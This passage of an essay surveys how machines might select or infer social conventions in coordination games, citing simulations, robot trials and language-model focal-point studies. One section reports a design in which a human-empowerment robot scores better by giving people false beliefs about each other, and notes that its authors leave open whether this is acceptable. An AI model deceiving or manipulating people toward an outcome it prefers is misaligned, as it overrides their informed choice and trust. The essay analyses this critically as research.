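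A machine should also require more evidence when failure would be worse. If an injury lowered the payoff from hunting stag alone from 0 to −20, the threshold at x = 6 would rise from 0.6 to about 0.87. Two stag hunters would no longer be enough evidence in the earlier example, but three would. However, gathering evidence can also cause problems. For example, a robot that stops in the middle of a corridor to watch people blocks both sides.

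### Predictions that make themselves true

Suppose machines that always hunt hare make up 35 per cent of the partners a villager meets, and nobody can tell in advance whether a partner is a machine. Nine villagers in ten still hunt stag, so a villager's chance of meeting a stag hunter is 0.65 × 0.9, or 0.585, just below the threshold of 0.6. Villagers who learn from experience will therefore start to hunt hare. Anyone who checks the machines' forecast after that will find it accurate, although it was wrong when the machines arrived.

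The change is hard to reverse. Once only one villager in ten hunts stag, reprogramming every machine to hunt stag would raise the chance of meeting a stag hunter to just 0.415 (0.35 + 0.65 × 0.1).

If the villagers can recognise machines, they may hunt hare with machines and stag with one another. A machine that learns only from its own hunts would then predict its partners' choices correctly but wrongly infer that villagers also hunt hare with one another.

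Even if a machine can revise its prior, starting by hunting hare may change the behaviour it is trying to learn about. In the experiment in Uttar Pradesh, only 42 per cent of high-caste men chose stag again after choosing it when their partner chose hare. If people reacted to a machine in the same way, its early choices of hare would lead many of them to choose hare too, which would look like evidence of a hare convention. The machine could avoid this by watching people hunt with each other before it joined in.

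Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that introducing a powerful AI system can tip people into a different equilibrium, and that its timing and scale, among other details, may determine which one. They also treat prediction as a move in the game, because people adapt when they know that a machine is predicting them. They argue that the machine could not predict all these reactions too, because large deployments create situations with no precedent in past data, and because too many people, institutions and algorithms react for anyone to model them all together. This argument is more convincing for a labour market than for the village, where the only reaction that matters depends on a single threshold.

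Even a machine with a perfect model of people's reactions would have to choose which forecast to announce. If it announced that everyone would hunt stag, or that everyone would hunt hare, the forecast would come true as long as everyone believed it. Accuracy is therefore no reason to prefer either forecast, and whoever chooses between them is choosing the village's convention.

### People's claim to settle their own conventions

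Trivedi and colleagues think the people affected should take part in such choices. An open procedure lets people share what they know about their situation, object to a proposal and ask for reasons. An arrangement may also break down if people regard it as illegitimate and resist it or withdraw. Reasonable people also disagree about values, so any objective a machine pursues will favour some people's values over others'.

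They add that machines can change what people want. The villagers might come to enjoy whatever convention a machine established, so their later contentment would be poor evidence that the machine had chosen well. Myerson held preferences fixed because of a similar worry.

Trivedi and colleagues treat legitimacy as a limit on what a machine may do, not a consideration to weigh against efficiency. This view is plausible for consequential decisions, which are their main concern, but seems too strict for small ones. Few people would demand a vote on which side of an empty corridor to use. Their claim that people abandon illegitimate arrangements draws on institutions such as markets and courts, and people may care much less about how a minor convention began. People have a stronger claim to take part in the decision in the stag hunt, because changing the convention could make those who prefer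 hunting alone worse off.

### A robot that assumes no equilibrium

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents a design for a robot that forecasts people's behaviour without first selecting an equilibrium. The robot's objective is to increase people's power, roughly the number of goals each person could achieve. It does not try to learn which goals people have, because goals change and cannot be identified from behaviour.

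To see how its actions would affect people's power, the robot has to forecast what a person with a given goal would do. The forecast combines habit with imperfect calculation. The probability that the person takes action a is

ν × H(a) + (1 − ν) × e^(βQ(a)) / Σ e^(βQ(b)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions b. H(a) is the probability of a when the person acts from habit, and ν is how often habit decides. Q(a) is the person's own estimate of how well a would serve the goal, and a higher β means that the person more reliably picks the action with the best estimate.

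The estimate Q depends on fixed beliefs about what other people will do. These beliefs reflect social norms and, unlike beliefs in a Nash equilibrium, need not be correct. Heitzig and Potham's robot can therefore forecast each person separately, before it decides how to act. The robot assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it has not publicly ruled out. This gives it an incentive to make commitments, since a person who knows what the robot will do can plan better.

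The same formula can describe the stag hunt if we use meat in place of goals. Suppose Ann and Ben each act from habit half the time and calculate the other half. When acting from habit, they hunt stag nine times in ten. Each also thinks the other is only 30 per cent likely to hunt stag. At x = 6, stag then seems worth 3 and hare 6, so with β = 1, they choose stag only about 5 per cent of the time when they calculate. Overall, each hunts stag with a probability of 0.47, and they choose differently about half the time, which neither criterion would predict.

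Heitzig and Potham's main example of a convention is driving. The robot knows that the norm is to drive on the right and that collisions reduce people's power. It assumes that most drivers expect most others to keep right, so it predicts that they will do so and keeps right too.

The reasoning changes if the robot meets one driver on an otherwise empty road. If the driver has no habit of keeping to one side and the robot doesn't commit to a side, the driver is equally likely to choose left or right, and they may collide. If the robot commits to a side, the driver will probably choose the same one, so either side works equally well. If the driver has a habit of keeping right, committing to the right works better.

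Neither risk dominance nor payoff dominance could have determined the side here. The robot predicts the convention from people's habits and beliefs, which its designers have to supply. If they supplied habits from the wrong country, the robot would commit to the wrong side. The design therefore still needs a prior, but one about individual people instead of equilibria. Heitzig and Potham themselves warn that a robot could end up with a convenient but inaccurate model of human behaviour.

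Their driving example is also an argument, not an experiment. In their simulation, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of one person's way. The robot succeeded in all five runs, but the simulation did not test coordination between people.

### Two problems with the design

The robot may gain by giving people false beliefs about each other. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with a game in which each person's payoff is their chance of achieving a goal.

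| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3/4, 3/4 | 1/3, 1 |
| Ann defects | 1, 1/3 | 1/6, 1/6 |

In each of the two equilibria without randomising, one person cooperates and the other defects. But if the robot can convince each person that the other will defect, both cooperate, because 1/3 is better than 1/6, and each then has a 3/4 chance of success. With the simulation's settings, the robot's objective is about −4.0 when both are deceived and −12.6 in either equilibrium, so the robot does better by deceiving them.

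Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better outcome might justify the deception, and they leave open whether it is undesirable. They also propose a possible remedy, which is to penalize any gap between what people believe about each other and what they do. This would discourage the deception in the table, where each person wrongly expects the other to defect. It would not work in the stag hunt. If the robot falsely told Ann and Ben each that the other was already planning to hunt stag, both would hunt stag, and their beliefs would match what happened.

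The equations can also have more than one solution when a situation can recur. Heitzig and Potham give an example with one person, who can stay in a good situation or leave it permanently. Staying is less valuable to someone likely to leave by mistake later, and the less valuable staying seems, the more likely the mistake becomes. At one value of β, the equations hold if the person's probability of staying is 0.52, 0.59 or 0.72.

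They had hoped to select one solution by raising β gradually from zero, much as the logit method selects an equilibrium, but this example made them doubt that this would always work. A robot would again need a selection rule here, even with only one person involved. The solution is unique if no situation can recur.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid the second problem by considering only situations that can't recur and by taking the forecast of human behaviour as given. The forecast can allow for people adapting to what the robot has done. Heitzig and Potham still think the robot might manipulate people's expectations in coordination games, and they say that predictions that alter behaviour are an unsolved problem.

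### When following people works badly

A machine that has to act before it has seen anyone choose can't avoid having a prior. Even if it treats stag and hare as equally likely, hare is the better choice at x = 6, so until it learns more, the machine behaves exactly as if it had imposed risk dominance.

The existing convention may also be bad for everyone. On the second of Myerson's islands, a machine that learned the local convention perfectly would be aggressive and help keep people at payoffs of 20 each when they could have 50. By not imposing a criterion, the machine would help preserve a convention that the islanders might all want to change.

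A binding commitment is one way to offer people an alternative without forcing it on them. Suppose a machine commits to hunting stag with anyone it meets, and the villagers trust the commitment. A villager who hunted hare out of doubt can now get 10 by hunting stag, while one who prefers hunting alone can carry on as before. Their responses would also help the machine tell these two kinds of villager apart, which their ordinary choices do not. The machine gives up 6 whenever its partner hunts hare, so somebody has to be willing to accept that loss.

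Deferring to people is harder when they disagree. Suppose Ann prefers Luigi's and Ben prefers Fabio's, but they usually eat at Luigi's. A machine that books Luigi's every week follows their convention but also favours Ann, while booking Fabio's would favour Ben. The machine could instead ask them or suggest taking turns.

People may also exploit a machine that always gives way. Zhang, AL-Sunni and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Safe Control in the Presence of Self-Seeking Humans*, modelled this with self-driving cars and human drivers who gradually adopt whichever behaviour has the higher payoff. In one scenario, a driver facing a car that gives way gets 96.8 for pushing ahead and 65.5 for being careful, so if the cars always give way, every driver learns to push ahead. The chance of a crash rises from 0.078 per cent when both are careful to 0.109 per cent when only the car is.

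Pushing ahead is much less attractive against a car that might do the same, because a driver then gets −69.2 for pushing ahead and 17.9 for being careful. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, drivers would stay careful if the car gave way slightly less than 74 per cent of the time. The chance of a crash would then be about 0.086 per cent, even though the car was sometimes aggressive.

These results come from theory and simulation, but Zhang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which most people eventually stopped cooperating with bots that always cooperated. The remedy requires good knowledge of the payoffs, because the highest safe rate of giving way, calculated with the same formula, ranges from about 1 to 95 per cent across their four scenarios. But in two of the four, always giving way led to the lowest risk.

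The objection also applies only to some games. A driver gains when the other car gives way, but a hare hunter in the basic stag hunt gets x whatever the partner does. Nobody in the corridor gains from a collision. A machine can also let people settle a convention without giving way to everyone. If the convention is that the first car to arrive goes first, the machine can follow it without letting others jump the queue.

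### Agreements between developers

Machines from different developers also have to coordinate with each other. Suppose one company's delivery robots always keep left and another's always keep right. Each fleet follows an equilibrium strategy and works perfectly when tested alone, but the two collide whenever they meet.

This is a reason for developers to agree on a selection procedure before they release their machines. They could agree on what counts as a fair outcome, at least for the encounters where failure would do the most harm. They might also need to agree on how their machines form beliefs about facts that only one side knows. Otherwise, one machine may make a threat because it predicts that the other will give in, while the other refuses because it predicts that the threat won't be carried out.

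Such an agreement may solve too narrow a problem. The underlying difficulty is that a machine knows too little about its partner, which can cause failures other than choosing different equilibria. Developers who could coordinate every detail might as well build a single machine. If they can't, a machine that depends on its partner following the agreed strategy exactly will do badly when the partner makes a mistake or comes from a developer outside the agreement. A limited agreement could still help in the most dangerous cases, so developers have reason to seek one while also building machines that cope with unfamiliar partners.

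People are not parties to these agreements between developers. If every developer agreed that robots should keep right, the robots would stop colliding with each other, but they would all be on the wrong side in a town where people keep left. A robot does not know which equilibrium people have chosen, so it can only infer how likely each one is (*Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, 2020).

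## Simulations and trials of machines that infer a convention

Peters and colleagues apply this kind of inference in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*. Their robot shares an open space with two people, and all three pass through the same area on the way to their goals. Each player wants to arrive on time, avoid sharp or fast movements, and keep clear of the others. The robot knows everyone's goal but not how they will sort out who passes where, so it treats the equilibrium as a hidden quantity.

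### Inferring an equilibrium from movement

With two players, there are two types of equilibrium, which differ in who goes first while the other slows down. Whoever goes first has a slightly lower cost, much as in the battle of the sexes. With three players, Peters and colleagues found eight types. In two of them, everyone swerves a little and the group circles clockwise or anticlockwise. In the other six, the players cross one after another, with one type for each possible order. Every player has a lower cost when the group circles, so payoff dominance would rule out crossing one after another. If both directions have the same cost, it would not determine which way to circle.

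The robot works in four steps:

1. It draws 50 random sets of starting plans, with a plan for each player. A solver adjusts each set until it reaches a nearby equilibrium, where nobody can gain by a small change to their own plan.
2. Ten times a second, it predicts how everyone would move next under each of these candidate equilibria.
3. It compares the predictions with what people do. Each candidate's weight rises or falls according to how probable the observed movement was under that candidate, and candidates that turn out to be the same equilibrium pool their weights.
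4. It plays its own part in the candidate with the greatest weight.

Small differences in prediction error add up quickly. Suppose one candidate predicts a person's speed exactly and another is wrong by 0.3 units. With the experiment's settings, each comparison multiplies the odds in favour of the first candidate by about 1.6. After one second, or ten comparisons, the odds are about 90 to 1.

The first step contains a hidden prior, because all 50 candidates start with the same weight. If ten of them are the same equilibrium, that equilibrium starts with a probability of 20 per cent. This is a basin-of-attraction prior, since an equilibrium's probability is the share of starting plans that lead to it. The designers decide which starting plans to draw from. The robot can't infer an equilibrium that none of its samples reached. If only 2 per cent of starting plans lead to an equilibrium, all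 50 samples will miss it about 36 per cent of the time.

In 100 simulated runs, the robot only watched the players and predicted their paths over the next ten seconds. Its predictions were more accurate than those from a randomly chosen equilibrium, mainly in the middle of the ten seconds, when the players were passing each other. In another 100 runs, the robot took part, and all three players had lower costs than when it stuck to a random equilibrium. With five players, the robot gained even more, but each planning step took an average of 3.2 seconds, far too long for a robot that has to act every tenth of a second.

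A random equilibrium is a weak baseline because, if the eight types were equally common, it would match the other players' choice only one time in eight. Peters and colleagues did not test a robot that started from payoff dominance or risk dominance, and their simulation could not have tested either criterion fairly. The other two players were also simulated and followed an equilibrium drawn at random, so they were no more likely to choose circling because it was better for everyone. They also agreed with each other from the start and planned their movements by solving the same game as the robot, whereas real people might hesitate or disagree about who should go first.

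### Norms, personalities and a pilot with people

Bansal and colleagues gave their robot a more explicit prior. In their task, a robot arm and a person's arm each move an object across a shared surface. The robot computes the equilibria, discards any that is worse for both sides than another, and multiplies two probabilities for each that remains. One comes from a norm that favours letting whoever can finish soonest go first. The other comes from the person's apparent personality, which the robot infers from whether their movements so far fit equilibria that favour them or ones that favour the robot.

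Discarding the worse equilibria assumes that payoff dominance always holds. This did little harm in the shared workspace, where the main question was who should go first and each order favoured a different side. In the basic stag hunt, it would remove the hare equilibrium at every x below 10, so the robot could never learn that a village hunts hare.

The norm is also a strong prior. If the model measures time in seconds, an equilibrium becomes about 150 times as likely under the norm when the quicker side finishes a tenth of a second sooner. Evidence about personality would have to outweigh that factor to reverse the robot's prediction.

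The large reduction in collisions that Bansal and colleagues found came from 30 simulated trials and was relative to other robots that tried to finish quickly. A defensive robot, which planned for the most obstructive thing the person might do, was even safer but took the longest.

The results differed in a pilot study with six people. Each used a gamepad to steer a simulated arm and completed six trials with each of three robots: the one that inferred the equilibrium, the defensive one and a selfish one that always chose the equilibrium best for itself. The inferring robot finished about as quickly as the selfish one, and the defensive robot took 36 per cent longer than the selfish one. But the inferring robot had the most safety stops, in which the system halted both arms to prevent a collision. The sample was too small for significance tests, so the ranking could be due to chance.

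One explanation is that people were learning too. Safety stops became less frequent over the six trials with the defensive and selfish robots, whose behaviour was easy to predict. With the inferring robot, stops rose at first and then levelled off. A person can learn to wait for a robot that always goes first, but adapting to a robot that keeps revising its behaviour in response is harder. Bansal and colleagues also note that the robot could act faster than the people, which may have made waiting more attractive.

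This complicates the case for a machine that adapts. The selfish robot imposed an equilibrium, and people coordinated with it by giving way. Fewer collisions don't show that people were happy with this, and Bansal and colleagues doubt that people would want such a partner. A machine that adapts may still need to be predictable, for example by settling on one equilibrium once the evidence is reasonably clear.

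### Learning a convention from a few observations

Both robots solve the game while they are playing it, which is impractical in more complicated settings. Developers often use self-play instead, in which agents learn by trial and error while playing with other learners. The agents usually settle on a convention, but it may differ from that of the group they later join. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) added a few observations of that group to the training. Their method trains each agent to do well in the game and to give a high probability to the moves the group made.

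In their traffic game, ten agents drive around a grid, gaining 1 point for reaching a goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others right, and agents did worse when they moved to a group with the opposite convention. Adding 20 observed moves, two from each driver, to a new agent's self-play training was enough to guide it to the right convention. An agent that only imitated those moves drove badly, because it needed self-play to learn how to drive.

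The second game had many more possible conventions. A speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 symbols that had no meaning at the start. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol, so agents that had trained separately could not communicate. A relatively small number of observations was again enough to solve the problem.

The third game was a stag hunt on a grid. An agent got 1 for reaching a plant, and both agents got 5 if they reached the stag at the same moment. An agent that reached the stag alone got nothing. If each hunt were a single choice, these payoffs would be equivalent to x = 2, where both criteria select stag. But self-play did not lead to joint hunting in any run. Early in training, agents rarely reached the stag together, so they learned to collect plants before hunting could become rewarding. Self-play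 therefore has a hidden prior, which here favoured an equilibrium that neither criterion would select from the payoffs for a single hunt.

New agents often learned to hunt stag when given a moderate number of observations of agents that hunted together. Lerer and Peysakhovich also proved a related result for a simpler learning process, in games where moving closer to a convention gives the partner a reason to do the same. Starting this process from the observed moves never shrinks the basin of attraction of the observed convention, and the right observation enlarges it.

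All the partners in these experiments were artificial and already followed a stable convention. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, studied a harder problem mathematically, in which two players repeat a game without knowing each other's payoffs. Members of the population learn from experience, and any two of them do about as well together as they would in some efficient equilibrium. But a newcomer with no data about the population has no guarantee of cooperating with it, because members may recognise each other by an arbitrary signal.

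Suppose members begin with a three-round "handshake" and have two possible actions in each round, which gives 4³ = 64 possible openings. If all are equally likely, a machine that has seen half of them and guesses when it meets the rest will fail about 44 per cent of the time. Each extra round multiplies the number of openings by four, so a ten-round handshake has about a million. Imitating members throughout a 100-round game would involve about 10⁶⁰ possible histories.

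Loftin and colleagues reduce the problem by having the machine imitate members only until it has learned enough about its partner's payoffs. It then commits to a strategy that makes the partner's best reply at least about as good for the partner as their earlier play. The data required still grows exponentially, but with the length of the imitation phase instead of the whole game.

They call the second phase "coercive" because the machine stops adapting and relies on the partner to adapt to it. This is close to imposing an equilibrium, although the machine is meant to protect the partner's payoff. That protection depends on the machine having correctly inferred what the partner wants. Otherwise, it may commit to something the partner dislikes.

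### Priors that still matter after the evidence arrives

In the earlier village example, a few meetings corrected a wrong prior, but Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy show in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* that correcting a belief may not undo its effects. They tested a program in 78 repeated two-by-two games. The program started with one of ten kinds of prior over ten possible strategies for its partner, always including the true one. It often identified the true strategy within three to five rounds, yet the choice of prior could still affect average payoffs in games lasting 10,000 rounds.

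The prior shapes the machine's first moves, and the partner reacts to those moves. Suppose x = 6 and the partner always copies what the machine did in the previous round. A machine that expects hare hunts hare in the first round, so the partner will hunt hare in the second. Even if the machine now realizes that its partner is a copycat, switching to stag will earn nothing in the next round. A machine that plans only two rounds ahead will therefore keep hunting hare, which yields 12, compared with 0 + 10 = 10 from switching. A machine that plans three rounds ahead will switch, because stag then yields 20, compared with 18 from hare.

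In the experiments, planning further ahead sometimes increased the effect of the prior rather than reducing it, because looking further ahead revealed differences between the possible strategies and so changed the program's opening moves. The effects were modest. In the examples that Albrecht and colleagues plot, average payoffs under different priors stay within about 0.2 of each other on a scale from 1 to 4.

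Some priors had consistent effects. Giving more weight to partner strategies against which the program could earn a lot tended to raise its payoffs. Giving more weight to strategies that would let the partner earn a lot tended to raise the partner's payoff and the total. Albrecht and colleagues compare this to optimism. If the partner plays as the prior predicts, both reach a good outcome, and if not, the program soon learns otherwise. This supports starting with payoff dominance when early mistakes do little harm. The argument is weaker in a stag hunt with dangerous animals, or with partners who give up after one failure. The experiments also always included the partner's true strategy among those the program considered.

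### Language models and focal points

Language models learn a great deal about people from human writing, so they might recognise focal points that the payoffs don't reveal. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Their main comparison used three Llama models with 70 billion parameters, two Qwen models with 72 billion, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. They also tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

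The agreement score is the chance that two randomly drawn answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice scores about 1, and perfect agreement on a question with five options scores 5. The table shows average scores when players were trying to match. The standard prompt described each model's partner as another language model. The culture prompt described both players as coming from the relevant city and the partner as human.

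| Questions | People | Llama, standard prompt | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, standard prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 2.59 | 1.92 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.66 | 2.14 | 2.31 |

Models from the same family agree partly because they are similar. When Aharon and colleagues pooled models from different families, people clearly outscored the models on the Nottingham questions under the standard prompt. With the culture prompt, the pooled models matched or exceeded the human score.

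Models can score highly by matching each other without matching people. One Nottingham question offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match mostly chose Florida. Under the standard prompt, the models tended to pick whichever option came first in a shuffled list, and the culture prompt didn't help. When Aharon and colleagues told the models to choose the option most unlike the others, they mostly chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. This gave them a score of 2.86, close to the human score of 2.88. But a model that always chose Ontario would match a random person at most about 30 per cent of the time, while two random people would match each other about 58 per cent of the time.

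The culture prompt worked much better on a question about times of the week. People trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night. The models had mostly split between two answers, but with the prompt, nearly all their answers were Saturday night. However, the prompt both named a city and replaced the model partner with a human one, so the improvement may not come from cultural knowledge alone.

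Longer reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then chose the first option on the list. Choosing the first option is useless as a shared rule if the partner sees the options in a different order.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of order by asking open questions such as "name any city in the world". They compared 301 people in the United States with 16 models: Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and three smaller DeepSeek models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3, GPT-4o, o4-mini, Llama 3.3, two versions of Phi-4 and two of Qwen3. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer, averaged over 12 questions.

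| Players | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| All pairs of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Much of the models' success at matching comes from giving similar answers even when they have no reason to. The same similarity makes them worse than people at choosing different answers. But the models also responded to the incentive to match. Asked for a positive number, they answered "1" 6 per cent of the time when they had no reason to match and 79 per cent of the time when they were trying to. They switched from their usual answers to one that stands out, as people do with focal points.

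Telling the models that their partner was "another person" made little difference to their answers. When matching was rewarded, the agreement rate between copies rose by about one percentage point, which was not significant. The models' written reasoning did mention a human partner more often, so they had not ignored the information. Giving much the same answers would be reasonable if people and models had the same focal points, but the Florida and Ontario cases show that they sometimes don't.

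Showing a model what the relevant people have chosen before could give it a better prior, but these experiments don't test that. They cover pure matching problems, for which risk dominance and payoff dominance make no prediction, so they don't show how a model would weigh a focal option against one with a higher payoff or a lower risk.

### Conventions that imitations of people lose

Testing a machine with people is expensive, so researchers often use clones instead, which are programs trained to copy recorded human moves. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, examined which conventions such clones preserve. They used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. The team incurs a penalty when someone plays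 a card that doesn't fit.

For every card played, the researchers calculated the chance of failure from the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. If players fail less often than this, their hints are probably conveying more than they literally state. In 425 games between people, the actual failure rate was 26 percentage points below the calculated one. For a series of agents trained by reinforcement learning (not language models), the difference ranged from 2 points for the most literal agent to 22 for the one that read most into its partner's moves.

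People and the most advanced agent shared the most common convention, which is to play a card immediately after a partner names its colour. They differed most on a rarer convention, in which a hint about one card signals that the partner should play another. When people played a card they had no hints about immediately after a colour hint about a different card, they failed only 6 per cent of the time, although the chance of failure based on the literal content of the hints was 70 per cent. The agents almost never made this play.

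The clones of human players kept the conventions that people share with the agents but lost the ones specific to people. This may be partly because rare conventions give a clone few examples to learn from. A machine could therefore coordinate well with clones in a test and still misunderstand real players where human conventions are most distinctive. The human games came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions, so casual players may have fewer conventions for a clone to lose.

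An agent can also play well without learning all of a community's conventions. The most advanced agent averaged 24.2 points out of 25 when playing with a copy of itself, while the human games averaged 18.5. A developer who looked only at these scores would miss that the agent had never learned one of the conventions.

### People who play with machines or through them

Among these studies, only the pilot by Bansal and colleagues had people and machines respond to each other. Aharon and colleagues came closer than most by pairing GPT-oss models with choices that students had made in an earlier experiment. In this game, two players each assign every disc on a board to either themselves or the other player. If they agree on who gets a disc, that player receives its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value.

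Payoff dominance doesn't determine who should get a disc, because each player wants it. Risk dominance doesn't either, because the product of the deviation losses is the same whoever gets the disc. If the disc is worth 10, the player who gets it would lose 12 by deviating and the other would lose 2, so the product is 24 in both cases. A natural way to coordinate is to give each disc to the nearer player.

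With the standard prompt, each model earned an average of about 28.5 points for itself. But the students' choices earned 32.0 points when paired with GPT-oss-120B and only 18.8 with GPT-oss-20B. A test that scored only the machine would have rated the models about equally, even though GPT-oss-20B was much worse for its human partner. Because the students' choices were recorded, they couldn't change in response to the machine, whereas people's choices did in the pilot.

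People may also use machines to choose for them, which could change how often they coordinate. Suppose Ann and Ben win a prize if they name the same city, and each can either answer alone or pass on a model's answer. At the agreement rates Ballestero and colleagues measured, they would match about 31 per cent of the time if both answered alone and about 72 per cent if both used the same model. The experiment did not pair people with models, so the rate for a person facing a model is unknown.

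Suppose the mixed rate is 20 per cent. Deciding whether to use the model is then itself a coordination game. A person loses 52 percentage points by answering alone when the other uses the model, and 11 by using the model when the other answers alone. Using the model is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and it is the better choice if the other person is more than about 17 per cent likely to use it. If the mixed rate were above 31 per cent, using the model would be better whatever the other person did.

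The advantage becomes a disadvantage when people want to avoid each other, as when two families each look for a quiet beach, because two copies of a model choose the same place more often than two people do.
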